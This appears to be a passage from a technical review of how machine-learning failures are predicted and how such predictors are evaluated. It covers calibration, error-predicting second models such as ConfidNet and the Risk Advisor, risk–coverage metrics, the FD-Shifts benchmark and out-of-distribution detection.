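5. Everything else: chiefly incomplete training and distribution shift.

Recalibrating confidence scores with a strictly increasing function preserves their order, so it does not change the ranking error. To reduce that error, a developer needs a score that uses new information, such as disagreement among the models in an ensemble.

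Rabanser and Papernot tested the terms by varying one cause at a time. Larger networks came closer to the oracle on CIFAR-100 and on a dataset of car models. The gap was wider on images whose labels people disagreed about. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error on CIFAR-100 but left the gap nearly unchanged, while an ensemble of five networks reduced the gap most. In a smaller test with Google's Gemma 3 language models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, going from 4 billion to 12 billion parameters lowered the excess AURC from 0.107 to 0.082. The smaller model's excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Rabanser and Papernot sorted the questions by how much humans and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter probably includes questions that are merely hard.

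The five terms are more useful as a checklist than as a breakdown of the gap. As Rabanser and Papernot describe them in words, noise and approximation error together account for every error among the accepted answers, and the gap can't be larger than the error rate on those answers. Adding the ranking term makes the bound looser, so the terms don't show how much of the gap each cause contributes. The causes also interact. An ensemble is usually both more accurate and better at ranking than one network, so it is hard to attribute its whole advantage to ranking.

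### A clinical result that seems to disagree

Poor calibration can accompany poor failure prediction, even if recalibration leaves the ranking of predictions unchanged. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) trained models on intensive-care records and chest X-rays to predict which of 25 conditions each patient had, and withheld the predictions with the highest entropy. For every condition, the patients who had it were the rarer class. In all three model designs that combined records with X-rays, conditions with poor calibration for those patients tended to have worse selective performance.

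In this study, AUROC is the chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher predicted probability of it than a patient without it. Selective AUROC summarises AUROC among patients whose predictions are not withheld, as the threshold for withholding varies. MedFuse, the main model, had an average AUROC of 0.739 and a selective AUROC of 0.705. Withholding uncertain predictions reduced AUROC from 0.856 to 0.560 for acute cerebrovascular disease, which about 8% of patients had, but raised it from 0.676 to 0.714 for ordinary high blood pressure, which 44% had. The average calibration error looked low at 2.1%, but it was 49.2% among patients who had the condition and 8.9% among those who did not.

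A perfectly calibrated model can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gives 800 patients a 2% probability of a disease and 200 patients a 32% probability, and both figures are exactly right. Sixteen patients in the larger group and 64 in the smaller one have the disease. Since no probability exceeds 50%, the model answers "no" for everyone and is wrong about all 80 of them. Withholding the answers for the smaller group, which have the higher entropy, cuts the error rate from 8% to 2% and sends 64 of the 80 sick patients to a doctor, which is good failure prediction. But the AUROC falls from 0.83 for all 1,000 patients to 0.5 for the remaining 800, because those 800 all have the same predicted probability.

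The calibration error among the sick patients in this example is 74%, although the model is perfectly calibrated, because any probability below 100% looks too low when only patients who had the disease are counted. The study's figures suggest that this effect is large. About 7% of patients had gastrointestinal bleeding, so a model that gave everyone a 7% probability would have an error of about 93% among those who had it. The records-only model had an error of 91.6% among them, but its overall calibration error for that condition was 0.6%.

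The class-specific error therefore partly measures how rare a condition is and how poorly the model separates patients who have it from those who don't. Both can also lower the selective AUROC, so the correlation doesn't show that poor calibration caused the poor selective performance. Two of the study's interventions support this reading. Temperature scaling left MedFuse's selective AUROC at 0.705, as it must for yes-or-no predictions. Giving rare positive cases more weight in training raised the selective AUROC to 0.764, even though the overall calibration error rose from 2.1% to 4.9%. Lechuga López and colleagues describe the improvements as small and rarely significant for individual conditions.

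Calibration that differs between classes can still damage a ranking. Suppose answers of "pneumonia" with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, and answers of "no pneumonia" with 80% confidence are right 85% of the time. A single threshold then accepts the less reliable answers first. Recalibrating each class separately would reverse this order, which applying the same increasing function to every confidence cannot do. The study is also right that an average over all patients can hide serious problems with a rare condition.

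### Where calibration is indispensable

Estimating a failure rate from confidence scores requires calibration. Ranking answers by how likely they are to fail is not enough. A perfect failure predictor would give the failure rate p without labels, but calibration on the operating distribution is sufficient. If, for every s, answers with confidence s are right a fraction s of the time, then the average of one minus confidence is p.

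The confidence scores from Gogulapati's overconfident network ranked errors well but would have given a poor estimate of its failure rate. The average top probability on held-out images implied a failure rate of 1.9%, when the actual rate was 7.6%.

A monitor that is calibrated on one distribution may not be calibrated on another. The invented driving model's failure rate rises from 0.59% to 2.55% in a mountain town with more bends. Before the move, a monitor that gives every frame a 0.59% chance of failure is calibrated, and so is a more detailed one that gives 0.1% to straight frames and 5% to bends. In the town, only the detailed monitor's predictions still average to the true failure rate. Distinguishing more finely between inputs thus helps keep the estimate accurate when only the mix of inputs changes. If fog makes the model fail on 20% of bends, both monitors are wrong. The statistical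 guarantee that comes with conformal thresholds also depends on how similar the new inputs are to the calibration data.

Ranking can also get worse under distribution shift. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap to the oracle widened as they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more strongly, and when they tested a cancer detector on images from a different hospital system.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

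Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, a method for estimating a model's accuracy after a distribution shift, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Suppose a model is right on 92% of labelled images from the original distribution. The tester finds the confidence threshold that 92% of all the labelled images exceed, then measures what percentage of unlabelled images from the new distribution exceed it. If 75% do, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

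The threshold method avoids the problem with Gogulapati's network, because a strictly increasing change to all the scores moves the threshold with them and leaves the estimate unchanged. The estimate is accurate if the number of wrong answers above the threshold equals the number of right answers below it, on the new data as on the old. If the shift produces many confident errors, the wrong answers above the threshold outnumber the right answers below it, and the estimate is too optimistic. Garg and colleagues reported estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

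Another approach compares the answers of two networks trained from different random starts. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2022) shows that their expected disagreement rate equals their expected error rate if the ensemble of all such networks is calibrated. Suppose 90% of networks label a group of images "dog" and 10% label them "fox", and 90% of the images show dogs and the rest show foxes. Two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. A randomly chosen network wrongly answers "dog" 9% of the time and "fox" 9% of the time, so its error rate is also 18%.

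Under distribution shift, the ensemble may no longer be calibrated, and shared mistakes make disagreement lower than the error rate. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) corrects for this using many networks. On some shifts, if both axes are suitably rescaled, the networks' accuracies on new data form a straight line when plotted against their accuracies on old data. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of networks, plotted the same way, then follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the tester can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on new data from its known accuracy on old data.

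Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can work for every shift. If a hospital changes its criteria for diagnosing a disease, the scans, the model's confidence and its agreement with other models all stay the same, but the failure rate can change. Only labels from the new setting would reveal the change. If the failure rate is about 10%, a random sample of 400 labelled cases is enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points, whatever caused the shift.

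## Can a second model learn to predict the first one's errors?

A second model can learn to predict the first one's errors, but for accurate image classifiers it usually ranks answers by their chance of being correct only slightly better than the classifier's own top probability does. A second model helps more when it has information that the first model lacked or failed to use.

The recipe has three steps.

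1. Run the finished main model on labelled examples.
2. Mark each answer as right or wrong, or record the size of the error.
3. Train a second model to predict that record from the input, the main model's output, its internal features, or a combination of these.

The second model's prediction is used as the confidence score or failure score, and computing it often takes only one extra pass per input. By comparison, *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) cites a dropout monitor for a steering network that needed 128 passes.

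Totakura and Chakraborty (2026), in *MetaErr*, use a simple version of this approach. Their second model sees only the image and learns from held-out examples to predict whether the main model will classify it correctly. They deliberately trained the main model to be inaccurate so that it would make plenty of errors, and it classified 64.08% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. On the 80% of images the second model rated most likely to be classified correctly, they report an accuracy of 80.07%, compared with 78.76% when they selected images by the main model's top probability and 81.10% when they combined the two scores.

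These figures can't all be correct. If a model is right on 64.08% of all images, it can be right on at most 80.1% of any four-fifths of them, because 64.08/0.8 = 80.1. The second model's result is almost at this maximum, and the combined score is above it. The same problem appears on the other two datasets, so the paper is not good evidence of how well the recipe works.

### Too few errors to learn from

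The main difficulty is that an accurate model provides few examples of failure. If the first model is right on 99% of 10,000 labelled images, the second has 100 errors and 9,900 correct answers to learn from, so it could reach 99% accuracy by predicting "right" every time.

The main model's training set is much larger, but the model has already fitted it. In one experiment by Corbière and colleagues, a network correctly classified 95.6% of its CIFAR-100 training images but only 66.0% of held-out images. A second model trained on the same images therefore sees a much smaller proportion of errors than it will see in use, and possibly errors of a different kind. *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss* (2021) found that error predictors for ImageNet classifiers tended to overfit for this reason, and proposed a loss function that separates right and wrong answers more sharply.

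Developers have other ways to give the second model more to learn from. Held-out data gives a fair sample of the main model's errors, but reserving more of it leaves less for training the main model. A deliberately weakened copy of the main model makes more errors, though they may differ from those of the finished model. Developers can also train the second model to predict a continuous score instead of just right or wrong. It can then learn from correct answers too, because the score distinguishes a narrow success from a clear one.

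### ConfidNet and the true-class probability

ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a continuous target called the true-class probability, which is the softmax probability that the classifier gives to the right class. This target equals the top probability when the classifier's answer is right and is lower when the answer is wrong. For example, if the second class is the right one in the earlier three-class output with probabilities of 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005, the top probability is fairly high at 0.727, but the true-class probability is only 0.268.

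For a classifier with K classes, two thresholds follow from the fact that the probabilities add up to 1:

- If the true-class probability is above 1/2, the answer is right, because no other class can have as much.
- If it is below 1/K, the answer is wrong, because the largest of K probabilities must be at least 1/K.

Between the thresholds, the answer can be right or wrong. With three classes, an answer with a true-class probability of 0.40 is right if the other two classes have 0.35 and 0.25, but wrong if they have 0.45 and 0.15. The range between the thresholds runs from 0.1 to 0.5 with ten classes, and from 0.001 to 0.5 with 1,000. Corbière and colleagues found that the true-class probabilities of right and wrong answers overlap very little in practice, possibly because networks are overconfident and give few intermediate probabilities.

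This clean separation isn't available when the classifier is in use, because computing the true-class probability requires the right answer, so ConfidNet estimates it from the classifier's features. The developer first freezes the classifier and feeds its last features before the output layer into five further layers, which return a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between that number and the true-class probability. The developer then fine-tunes a copy of the layers that compute the features, so the classifier's own answers don't change.

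Even a perfect estimate of the true-class probability would not always give the best ranking. Suppose the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. For an input with probabilities of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225, the average true-class probability is 0.55² + 0.225² + 0.225² = 0.40. For an input with 0.5, 0.5 and 0, it is 0.50. ConfidNet would give the second answer a higher confidence score, although that answer has a 50% chance of being right and the first has 55%. A right-or-wrong target doesn't have this flaw, since its average is the chance that the answer is right. The argument for the true-class probability is therefore that it is easier to learn when errors are scarce.

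The table reports average precision, which is roughly the share of alarms that flag real errors, averaged over all levels of error detection. Random guessing scores the same as the error rate, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. CamVid is a dataset of road scenes in which the network labels every pixel.

| Dataset and network | Top probability | Dropout | Trust Score | ConfidNet | ConfidNet trained on held-out data |
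|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, simple network | 37.7% | 38.2% | 52.2% | 57.4% | 33.4% |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 35.1% | 38.5% | 35.9% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| SVHN house numbers | 48.2% | 43.9% | 43.3% | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4% | 46.4% | 38.1% | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 72.6% | 66.8% | 73.7% | 73.9% |
| CamVid | 48.5% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 50.5% | 50.2% |

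ConfidNet beat the top probability in every row, but its AUROC was only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points higher. Training it on a right-or-wrong target instead of the continuous one lowered average precision from 49.9% to 48.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.5% to 49.0% on CamVid. Jaeger and colleagues later retested ConfidNet on a wider range of failures.

The last column shows how much the scarcity of errors matters. In three of the six rows, ConfidNet trained on held-out data did worse than the top probability, which needs no second model. The held-out set was a tenth of the data. For MNIST that was about 6,000 images, and the networks got more than 97% of them right, which left fewer than 180 errors to learn from. On CIFAR-100, about 5,000 held-out images contained some 1,700 errors, and training ConfidNet on them worked slightly better than using the training set.

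### Predicting steering errors from saliency maps

Mohseni and colleagues took the weakened-model approach in their 2019 study of steering. Their main model was PilotNet, a small network that computes a steering-wheel angle from a camera image. They trained it on 54,000 greyscale frames from one front camera, with no navigation data. An image of a junction may not show which way the driver intends to turn, and this could explain some of PilotNet's large errors at junctions.

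Mohseni and colleagues' failure predictor had the same design as PilotNet but took saliency maps as input instead of camera images. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output, such as lane markings. They made the maps with a weakly trained PilotNet, because a highly accurate one would have given the predictor too few weaknesses to learn from. The predictor started from PilotNet's image-processing layers and learned to predict the difference between PilotNet's steering angle and the recorded one.

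Using their five-degree threshold for failure, they compared the share of failures this predictor detected with the share detected by a predictor trained on the camera images themselves.

| Steering-wheel angle | Failures detected from saliency maps | Failures detected from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

Mohseni and colleagues call these percentages the safety gained, but they don't report a false-alarm rate, so we can't tell from them whether there was a net gain. An alarm that sounded on a random 42% of frames would also detect about 42% of failures. Suppose the system fails on 100 of 10,000 frames. With a detection rate of 42% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the driver would get 42 true alarms and 495 false ones. The study also didn't test whether a driver could take over in time.

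The missing false-alarm rate also weakens the comparison between the two inputs, because a predictor that overestimates errors will raise more alarms and detect more failures whatever its input. Mohseni and colleagues report that the saliency-map predictor estimated the size of the error more accurately, which supports their preference for saliency maps. However, the predictor's advantage in detecting failures was large only at small steering angles, where it still missed 58% of them.

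*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes two later methods for driving that also don't need labelled examples of failure. SelfOracle trains a network to reconstruct ordinary driving images and raises an alarm when it reconstructs a new one poorly. ThirdEye computes a score from maps of the driving model's attention. Both methods detect unusual inputs or behaviour, which may not coincide with errors.

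### Trust Score and the Risk Advisor

ConfidNet needs access to the classifier's internal features. Trust Score and the Risk Advisor can work with any trained classifier, using only its predictions and labelled data such as its training set.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compute a Trust Score without learning from the classifier's errors. They remove outliers from each class in the training data. Then they divide a new input's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by its distance to the predicted class. If the distances are 6 and 3, the score is 2. A score below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one.

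The theorem behind Trust Score shows that, under certain conditions on the data, a classifier with a high score probably agrees with the best possible classifier. The classifier can still be wrong, because even the best possible one makes errors where classes overlap. Trust Score outperformed the classifier's own confidence on low- and medium-dimensional data, but high-dimensional data was harder. In the ConfidNet comparison, it likewise did clearly better than the classifier's confidence on the simple MNIST network but worse on CIFAR-10.

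In *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021) train the Risk Advisor, which consists of ten sets of decision trees, to predict which training examples a classifier got wrong. Its risk score is the average predicted probability of error plus the entropy of that prediction. The Risk Advisor divides the entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts, so that an operator can tell whether to withhold an answer or collect more data.

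Adding the entropy makes the score rise with the predicted probability of error only up to two-thirds, then fall. An input with a predicted 100% chance of failing gets a score of 1, the same as one with a 23% chance. This matters little if nearly all the predicted probabilities are low, but it could rank the inputs most likely to fail too low.

The Risk Advisor's gains depended heavily on the main model. On law-school records, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 for logistic regression, a simple classifier, compared with 0.70 for the classifier's own confidence. On census records, it reached 0.87 for a random forest, compared with 0.75. The gain for image networks was at most 0.02. When Lahoti and colleagues trained a random forest on heart patients from the United States and tested it on patients from several countries, the Risk Advisor did worse than the forest's own uncertainty score, with an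 AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.75.

### Error predictors for pretrained models

Much of the work since 2025 applies error predictors to large pretrained models that the user doesn't retrain. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) predicts the errors of models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with a list of possible captions. The list affects the chance of error. For example, a photograph of an American Eskimo dog is easier to classify if "Siberian husky" isn't on the list.

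ViLU gives its error predictor three inputs: the features of the image, the features of the chosen caption, and an average of all the captions' features, weighted according to the image. Errors are scarce, so ViLU gives them extra weight in training, equal to ln(1 + right answers/wrong answers). If 90% of the answers in a training batch are right, this weight is about 2.3.

Lafon and colleagues found that a right-or-wrong target worked better than predicting the main model's loss. This appears to contradict the ConfidNet result, since the true-class probability is a simple function of the cross-entropy loss. The results may differ because pretrained models make more errors on tasks they weren't trained for, which makes a continuous target less necessary. Lafon and colleagues report that ViLU gave consistent gains, but that earlier methods struggled to beat the top probability.

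*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) predicts a language model's errors from the probability the model assigns to the words in its input. The gains were especially clear for small models, which make more errors. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses the internal signals of models that control robots to predict their failures.

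Some developers also use the predictions to correct answers. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) adds one model that detects likely errors and another that classifies each by whether a person might make it. The system changes only the answers that appear to be mistakes a person probably wouldn't make. On a dataset of animal images, it reduced these mistakes by about 7.7% and raised accuracy from 76.9% to 77.6%.

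### When does a second model add information?

If a second model can predict errors better than the first model's own probabilities do, its predictions can be used to improve those probabilities. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for two-class classifiers. A second model can improve on the first one's estimate of its own loss only if the first is miscalibrated for some group of inputs that the second can identify.

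Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 90% probability of a disease, and 900 of them have it. The model looks calibrated. But 95% of the 800 adults have the disease, and only 70% of the 200 children do. If we again measure loss by the squared difference, the model's own estimate of its expected loss is 0.09 for everyone, while the true expected loss is 0.05 for adults and 0.25 for children. A second model that uses age can learn this difference, but the developer could also use the difference to change the first model's probabilities to 95% for adults and 70% for children, which would remove the second model's advantage.

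Rabanser and Papernot apply this result to selective classification, where a model's ability to predict its own mistakes limits how well it can choose which answers to withhold. The result also helps explain the Risk Advisor's findings, since flexible decision trees can find many patterns that logistic regression misses but fewer that a strong image network misses. A separate error predictor is still useful when the user can't change the main model, as with a purchased product.

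The second model can add more if it has information that the first never received. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys a model for reading X-rays and also has the patients' medical histories. No analysis of the X-ray alone could recover everything in those histories.

An error predictor can also use the outputs of networks trained for other tasks. Sun, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *See Yourself in Others*, predicted where a network would mislabel the pixels of a street scene. Using only that network's output and uncertainty, their predictor had an average precision of 0.413. This rose to 0.545 when they added a second network's estimates of distance, and to 0.590 when they also added a third network's estimates of the direction each surface faced. For example, if the first network labels an object as road, that label may be wrong if the other networks' estimates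 indicate that the object stands upright.

But a second model trained on the same examples as the first can lack the same kinds of data. If neither was trained on images of roads at night, the second has no basis for predicting which errors the first will make there. Sun and colleagues trained their predictor on one set of street scenes and tested it on night-time images from another. On the original scenes, its predictions had a correlation of 0.681 with actual errors, compared with 0.572 for the labelling network's entropy alone. On the night-time images, its correlation was lower than entropy's (0.544 compared with 0.578), although its average precision was higher (0.867 compared with 0.830).

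The Risk Advisor's ten sets of trees are likely to disagree about inputs far from the training data, and the risk score rises when they do. Their disagreement can show that an input is unfamiliar, but not whether the main model's answer is wrong.

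## How are failure predictors tested, and which ones do best?

Researchers test a failure predictor by running a model on labelled inputs, ordering its answers by confidence score, and counting the errors among answers that score above a threshold, for a range of thresholds. In the broadest tests on image classifiers, no published method has consistently beaten using the classifier's top softmax probability as the confidence score. For models that outline organs in medical scans, agreement among several networks is one of the best predictors. But the ranking of methods can change with the performance measure, the mix of test cases and the baseline.

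### The risk–coverage curve

Suppose we rank a classifier's ten answers from most to least confident, and the sixth and ninth are wrong. The table shows what happens as the operator accepts more of the answers.

| Answers accepted | 1 to 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among them | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.222 | 0.200 |
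| Accepted errors as a share of all ten answers | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under it, AURC, is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, and lower is better. Here it is about 0.086. A random order would give 0.2 on average, the overall error rate. A perfect order would put both errors last and give 0.031.

Excess AURC is the AURC minus the AURC of a perfect order, which comes to 0.055 for the ten answers. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, also divides this by the difference in AURC between a random and a perfect order, so that a perfect score gets 0 and a random one gets 1. The ten answers get 0.32 on this scale.

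Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed a different average called AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve. It uses the last row of the table, where the number of accepted errors is divided by the number of all answers instead of the number of accepted ones. The average is 0.07. If a is the classifier's accuracy, then for a large test set

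AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

This equals the chance that, of two answers drawn at random, the first is wrong and has the higher confidence.

The AUROC of the ten answers is 0.75, because the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of the 16 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The formula then gives an AUGRC of 0.06, not 0.07. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) explains the difference. A plain average over the ten points, which gives 0.07, counts each new error in full when the operator accepts it, while joining the points with straight lines counts only half of it at that step. The two results differ by the error rate divided by twice the number of answers. This difference is negligible for 10,000 answers, but it can change the result of a close comparison between classifiers on a small test set.

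### What each measure rewards

The next table compares the ten answers with three other invented cases, using plain averages throughout.

| Case | Places of the errors | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 9 | 0.75 | 0.086 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
| One more error | 6, 9, 10 | 0.90 | 0.096 | 0.031 | 0.08 |
| One very confident error | 1, 10 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.272 | 0.11 |
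| Three middling errors | 4, 5, 6 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.194 | 0.18 |

AUROC depends only on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, so it can favour a method that makes the classifier worse. The second case differs from the first only in that the classifier also gets its least confident answer wrong, yet the AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.90 because the new error is easy to detect. This matters because some failure predictors require a different training loss or dropout layers, which change the answers as well as the confidence scores. Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC for this reason. AURC correctly gets worse in the second case, but excess AURC improves, which makes it unsuitable for comparing methods that change the classifier's accuracy.

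AURC has a different weakness, which is that it penalizes errors among the most confident answers far more than other errors. When n answers are ranked from most to least confident, an error at place t adds (1/n)(1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/n) to AURC. In a list of ten, moving an error from first to second place therefore lowers AURC by 0.1, while moving it from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.011. Either move lowers AUGRC by 0.01. In the last two cases, the classifier with three errors of middling confidence has a better AURC than the one with a very confident error, even though it is less accurate and has a lower AUROC.

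Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10. One method had better accuracy and AUROC than another but a worse AURC, largely because four of its 446 errors were among the 27% of answers it was most confident in. The most confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or incorrectly labelled, so AURC can penalise a method heavily for mistakes in the test data.

Whether this weighting is a flaw depends on how the operator will use the system. Someone who accepts only the three most confident answers would be better off with the three middling errors, because none of the accepted answers would be wrong. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) uses excess AURC because it emphasises confident errors. In that study, excess AURC and AUGRC ranked the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. An operator who already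 knows the required coverage can compare the selective risk at that coverage instead of using either average.

### What FD-Shifts tested

The most influential comparison is FD-Shifts, which Jaeger and colleagues released in 2022 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2023. It tested methods from all four fields in which researchers claim to detect failures, using the same classifiers and kinds of failure.

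FD-Shifts uses six image collections: wildlife photographs from automatic cameras (iWildCam), tissue slides from several hospitals (CAMELYON-17), a regrouped version of ImageNet (BREEDS), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and SVHN house numbers. The tests cover four conditions:

- **No shift.** The test images come from the same source as the training images.
- **Corruption.** The images have the same kinds of defect as those in ImageNet-C.
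- **Sub-class shift.** The right label is still available, but the images show a new variety of the class or come from a new setting, such as another hospital.
- **New-class shift.** None of the classifier's labels is right. The new classes can resemble the old ones, as when a CIFAR-10 classifier receives CIFAR-100 images, or be very different, as when it receives house numbers.

Besides the softmax scores, dropout and ConfidNet, the benchmark included two methods that change how the classifier trains. Deep Gamblers adds an option to withhold the answer and treats training as a series of bets. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) trains a network to output a confidence estimate alongside its answer.

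The table gives AURC as a percentage for convolutional networks in five of the 23 test settings.

| Confidence score | Wildlife, no shift | Tissue, new hospital | CIFAR-100, no shift | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-10 with house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 6.2 | 14.3 | 7.0 | 28.9 | 42.9 |
| Top probability, averaged over dropout passes | 5.3 | 15.1 | 6.7 | 26.9 | 43.8 |
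| Maximum logit | 9.0 | 14.3 | 8.8 | 31.2 | 42.1 |
| ConfidNet | 14.3 | 13.2 | 7.3 | 29.0 | 42.7 |
| Deep Gamblers | 10.1 | 21.8 | 9.0 | 31.1 | 42.2 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 9.6 | 28.2 | 9.1 | 32.7 | 42.0 |

No published method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of settings. The top probability, from one pass or averaged over 50 dropout passes, was best or close to best in most settings without new classes. The specialised methods often did much worse outside the settings they were proposed for. There were exceptions, such as ConfidNet, which did better than both softmax baselines on tissue slides. The values in the last column are high for every method because any answer to an image of a house number is wrong.

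Whether ConfidNet beats dropout depends on the measure. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed the original finding that ConfidNet had a better AUROC than dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so it had the lower (better) AURC on both datasets. Dropout's AURC was 0.52% on CIFAR-10 and 6.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.53% and 7.3% for ConfidNet. On the wildlife photographs, ConfidNet's AURC was more than twice that of the plain top probability.

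FD-Shifts also tested whether separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps. Under the standard account, the aleatoric estimate should rank errors best on ordinary test images, and the epistemic estimate should do best on new classes. The first prediction generally held, but the second did not. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers, the epistemic estimate did worse, with an AURC of 45.3% against 42.9% for the aleatoric one.

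Changing the classifier often made more difference than changing the confidence score. On unshifted CIFAR-100, all twelve scores for the convolutional network had an AURC between 6.6% and 9.1%. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet reached 1.4% using its top probability as the confidence score. Jaeger and colleagues attribute such gains to higher accuracy, because the transformer's errors were about as hard to rank as the convolutional network's.

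When Traub and colleagues later rescored the 2022 benchmark with AUGRC, the three best methods changed on five of the six datasets. Still, none of them consistently beat the top probability, which was also the main finding in 2022. Dropout improved the top probability in most settings. Most progress since 2022 has come from improving the softmax score, through Cattelan and Silva's logit repairs or Zhu and colleagues' flat-minima training. CANARY's much smaller gains in 2026 are also consistent with the 2022 finding.

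### A rounding error in the baseline

Rounding errors have made the softmax baseline look worse than it is in some tests. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so the top probability rounds to exactly 1 if the top logit exceeds the others by more than about 17. Two answers with leads of 18 and 25 therefore get the same confidence score, although the classifier favours the second more strongly.

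Jaeger and colleagues discovered the problem when they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space, then found that it also affected the default 32-bit format. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, which was 98.8% accurate, 82% of top probabilities rounded to 1.

| Precision | AUROC, vision transformer | AUROC, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.693 | 0.920 |
| 32-bit | 0.859 | 0.937 |
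| 64-bit | 0.949 | 0.937 |

Using 64-bit numbers raised the transformer's AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949 and cut its AURC from 0.35% to 0.10%, without any change to the network. Temperature scaling with a temperature above 1 also helps, because it makes the leads smaller. If the tester has taken neither precaution, a new method that beats the top probability of a very confident classifier may owe some of its advantage to rounding.

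### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

As the example of apes and bears showed, out-of-distribution detection is a different task from error detection. The table gives the four possible cases.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Both kinds of detector should accept it | An out-of-distribution detector should accept it, causing a silent failure |
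| **Unfamiliar input** | An out-of-distribution detector should flag it, causing a false alarm | Both kinds of detector should flag it |

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that testers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. They illustrate this by brightening CIFAR-10 images. Their network is right on 93.7% of the original images, and its accuracy falls as the brightness increases. Suppose a tester mixes 10,000 original images with 10,000 brightened ones, and a perfect out-of-distribution detector flags all the brightened images and none of the originals. The table uses the paper's accuracies to calculate how well this detector would catch the network's errors.

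| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Share of all errors flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

At a brightness factor of 2, four out of five alarms are false. The detector also misses all 630 errors on the original images, however bright the other images are. Familiarity is a better proxy for correctness when the shift is severe, but any brightness cutoff for calling an image unfamiliar is arbitrary. The classifier's answer, however, can be checked directly against the label.

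Guérin and colleagues then tested six monitors on two network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar data, which included new classes, altered images and deliberate attacks. They found that excellent results at detecting out-of-distribution data could give a false impression of safety, and didn't identify the monitor that was best at catching errors. Monitors improved when the researchers fitted them without the training images that the network had misclassified, because a monitor fitted on those images learns to treat their features as normal. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which studies how to set a monitor's threshold, also judges monitors by how well they catch errors.

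Out-of-distribution detectors do best when the inputs belong to completely new classes. No answer to such an input can be right, so flagging it as unfamiliar never rejects a right answer. In FD-Shifts, the maximum logit and the Mahalanobis distance were among the best scores for classes very different from the training data. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with images from a smaller version of ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 18.5%, compared with 20.8% for the top probability. The test favoured these detectors, because the benchmark left out ordinary misclassifications when scoring new-class shifts.

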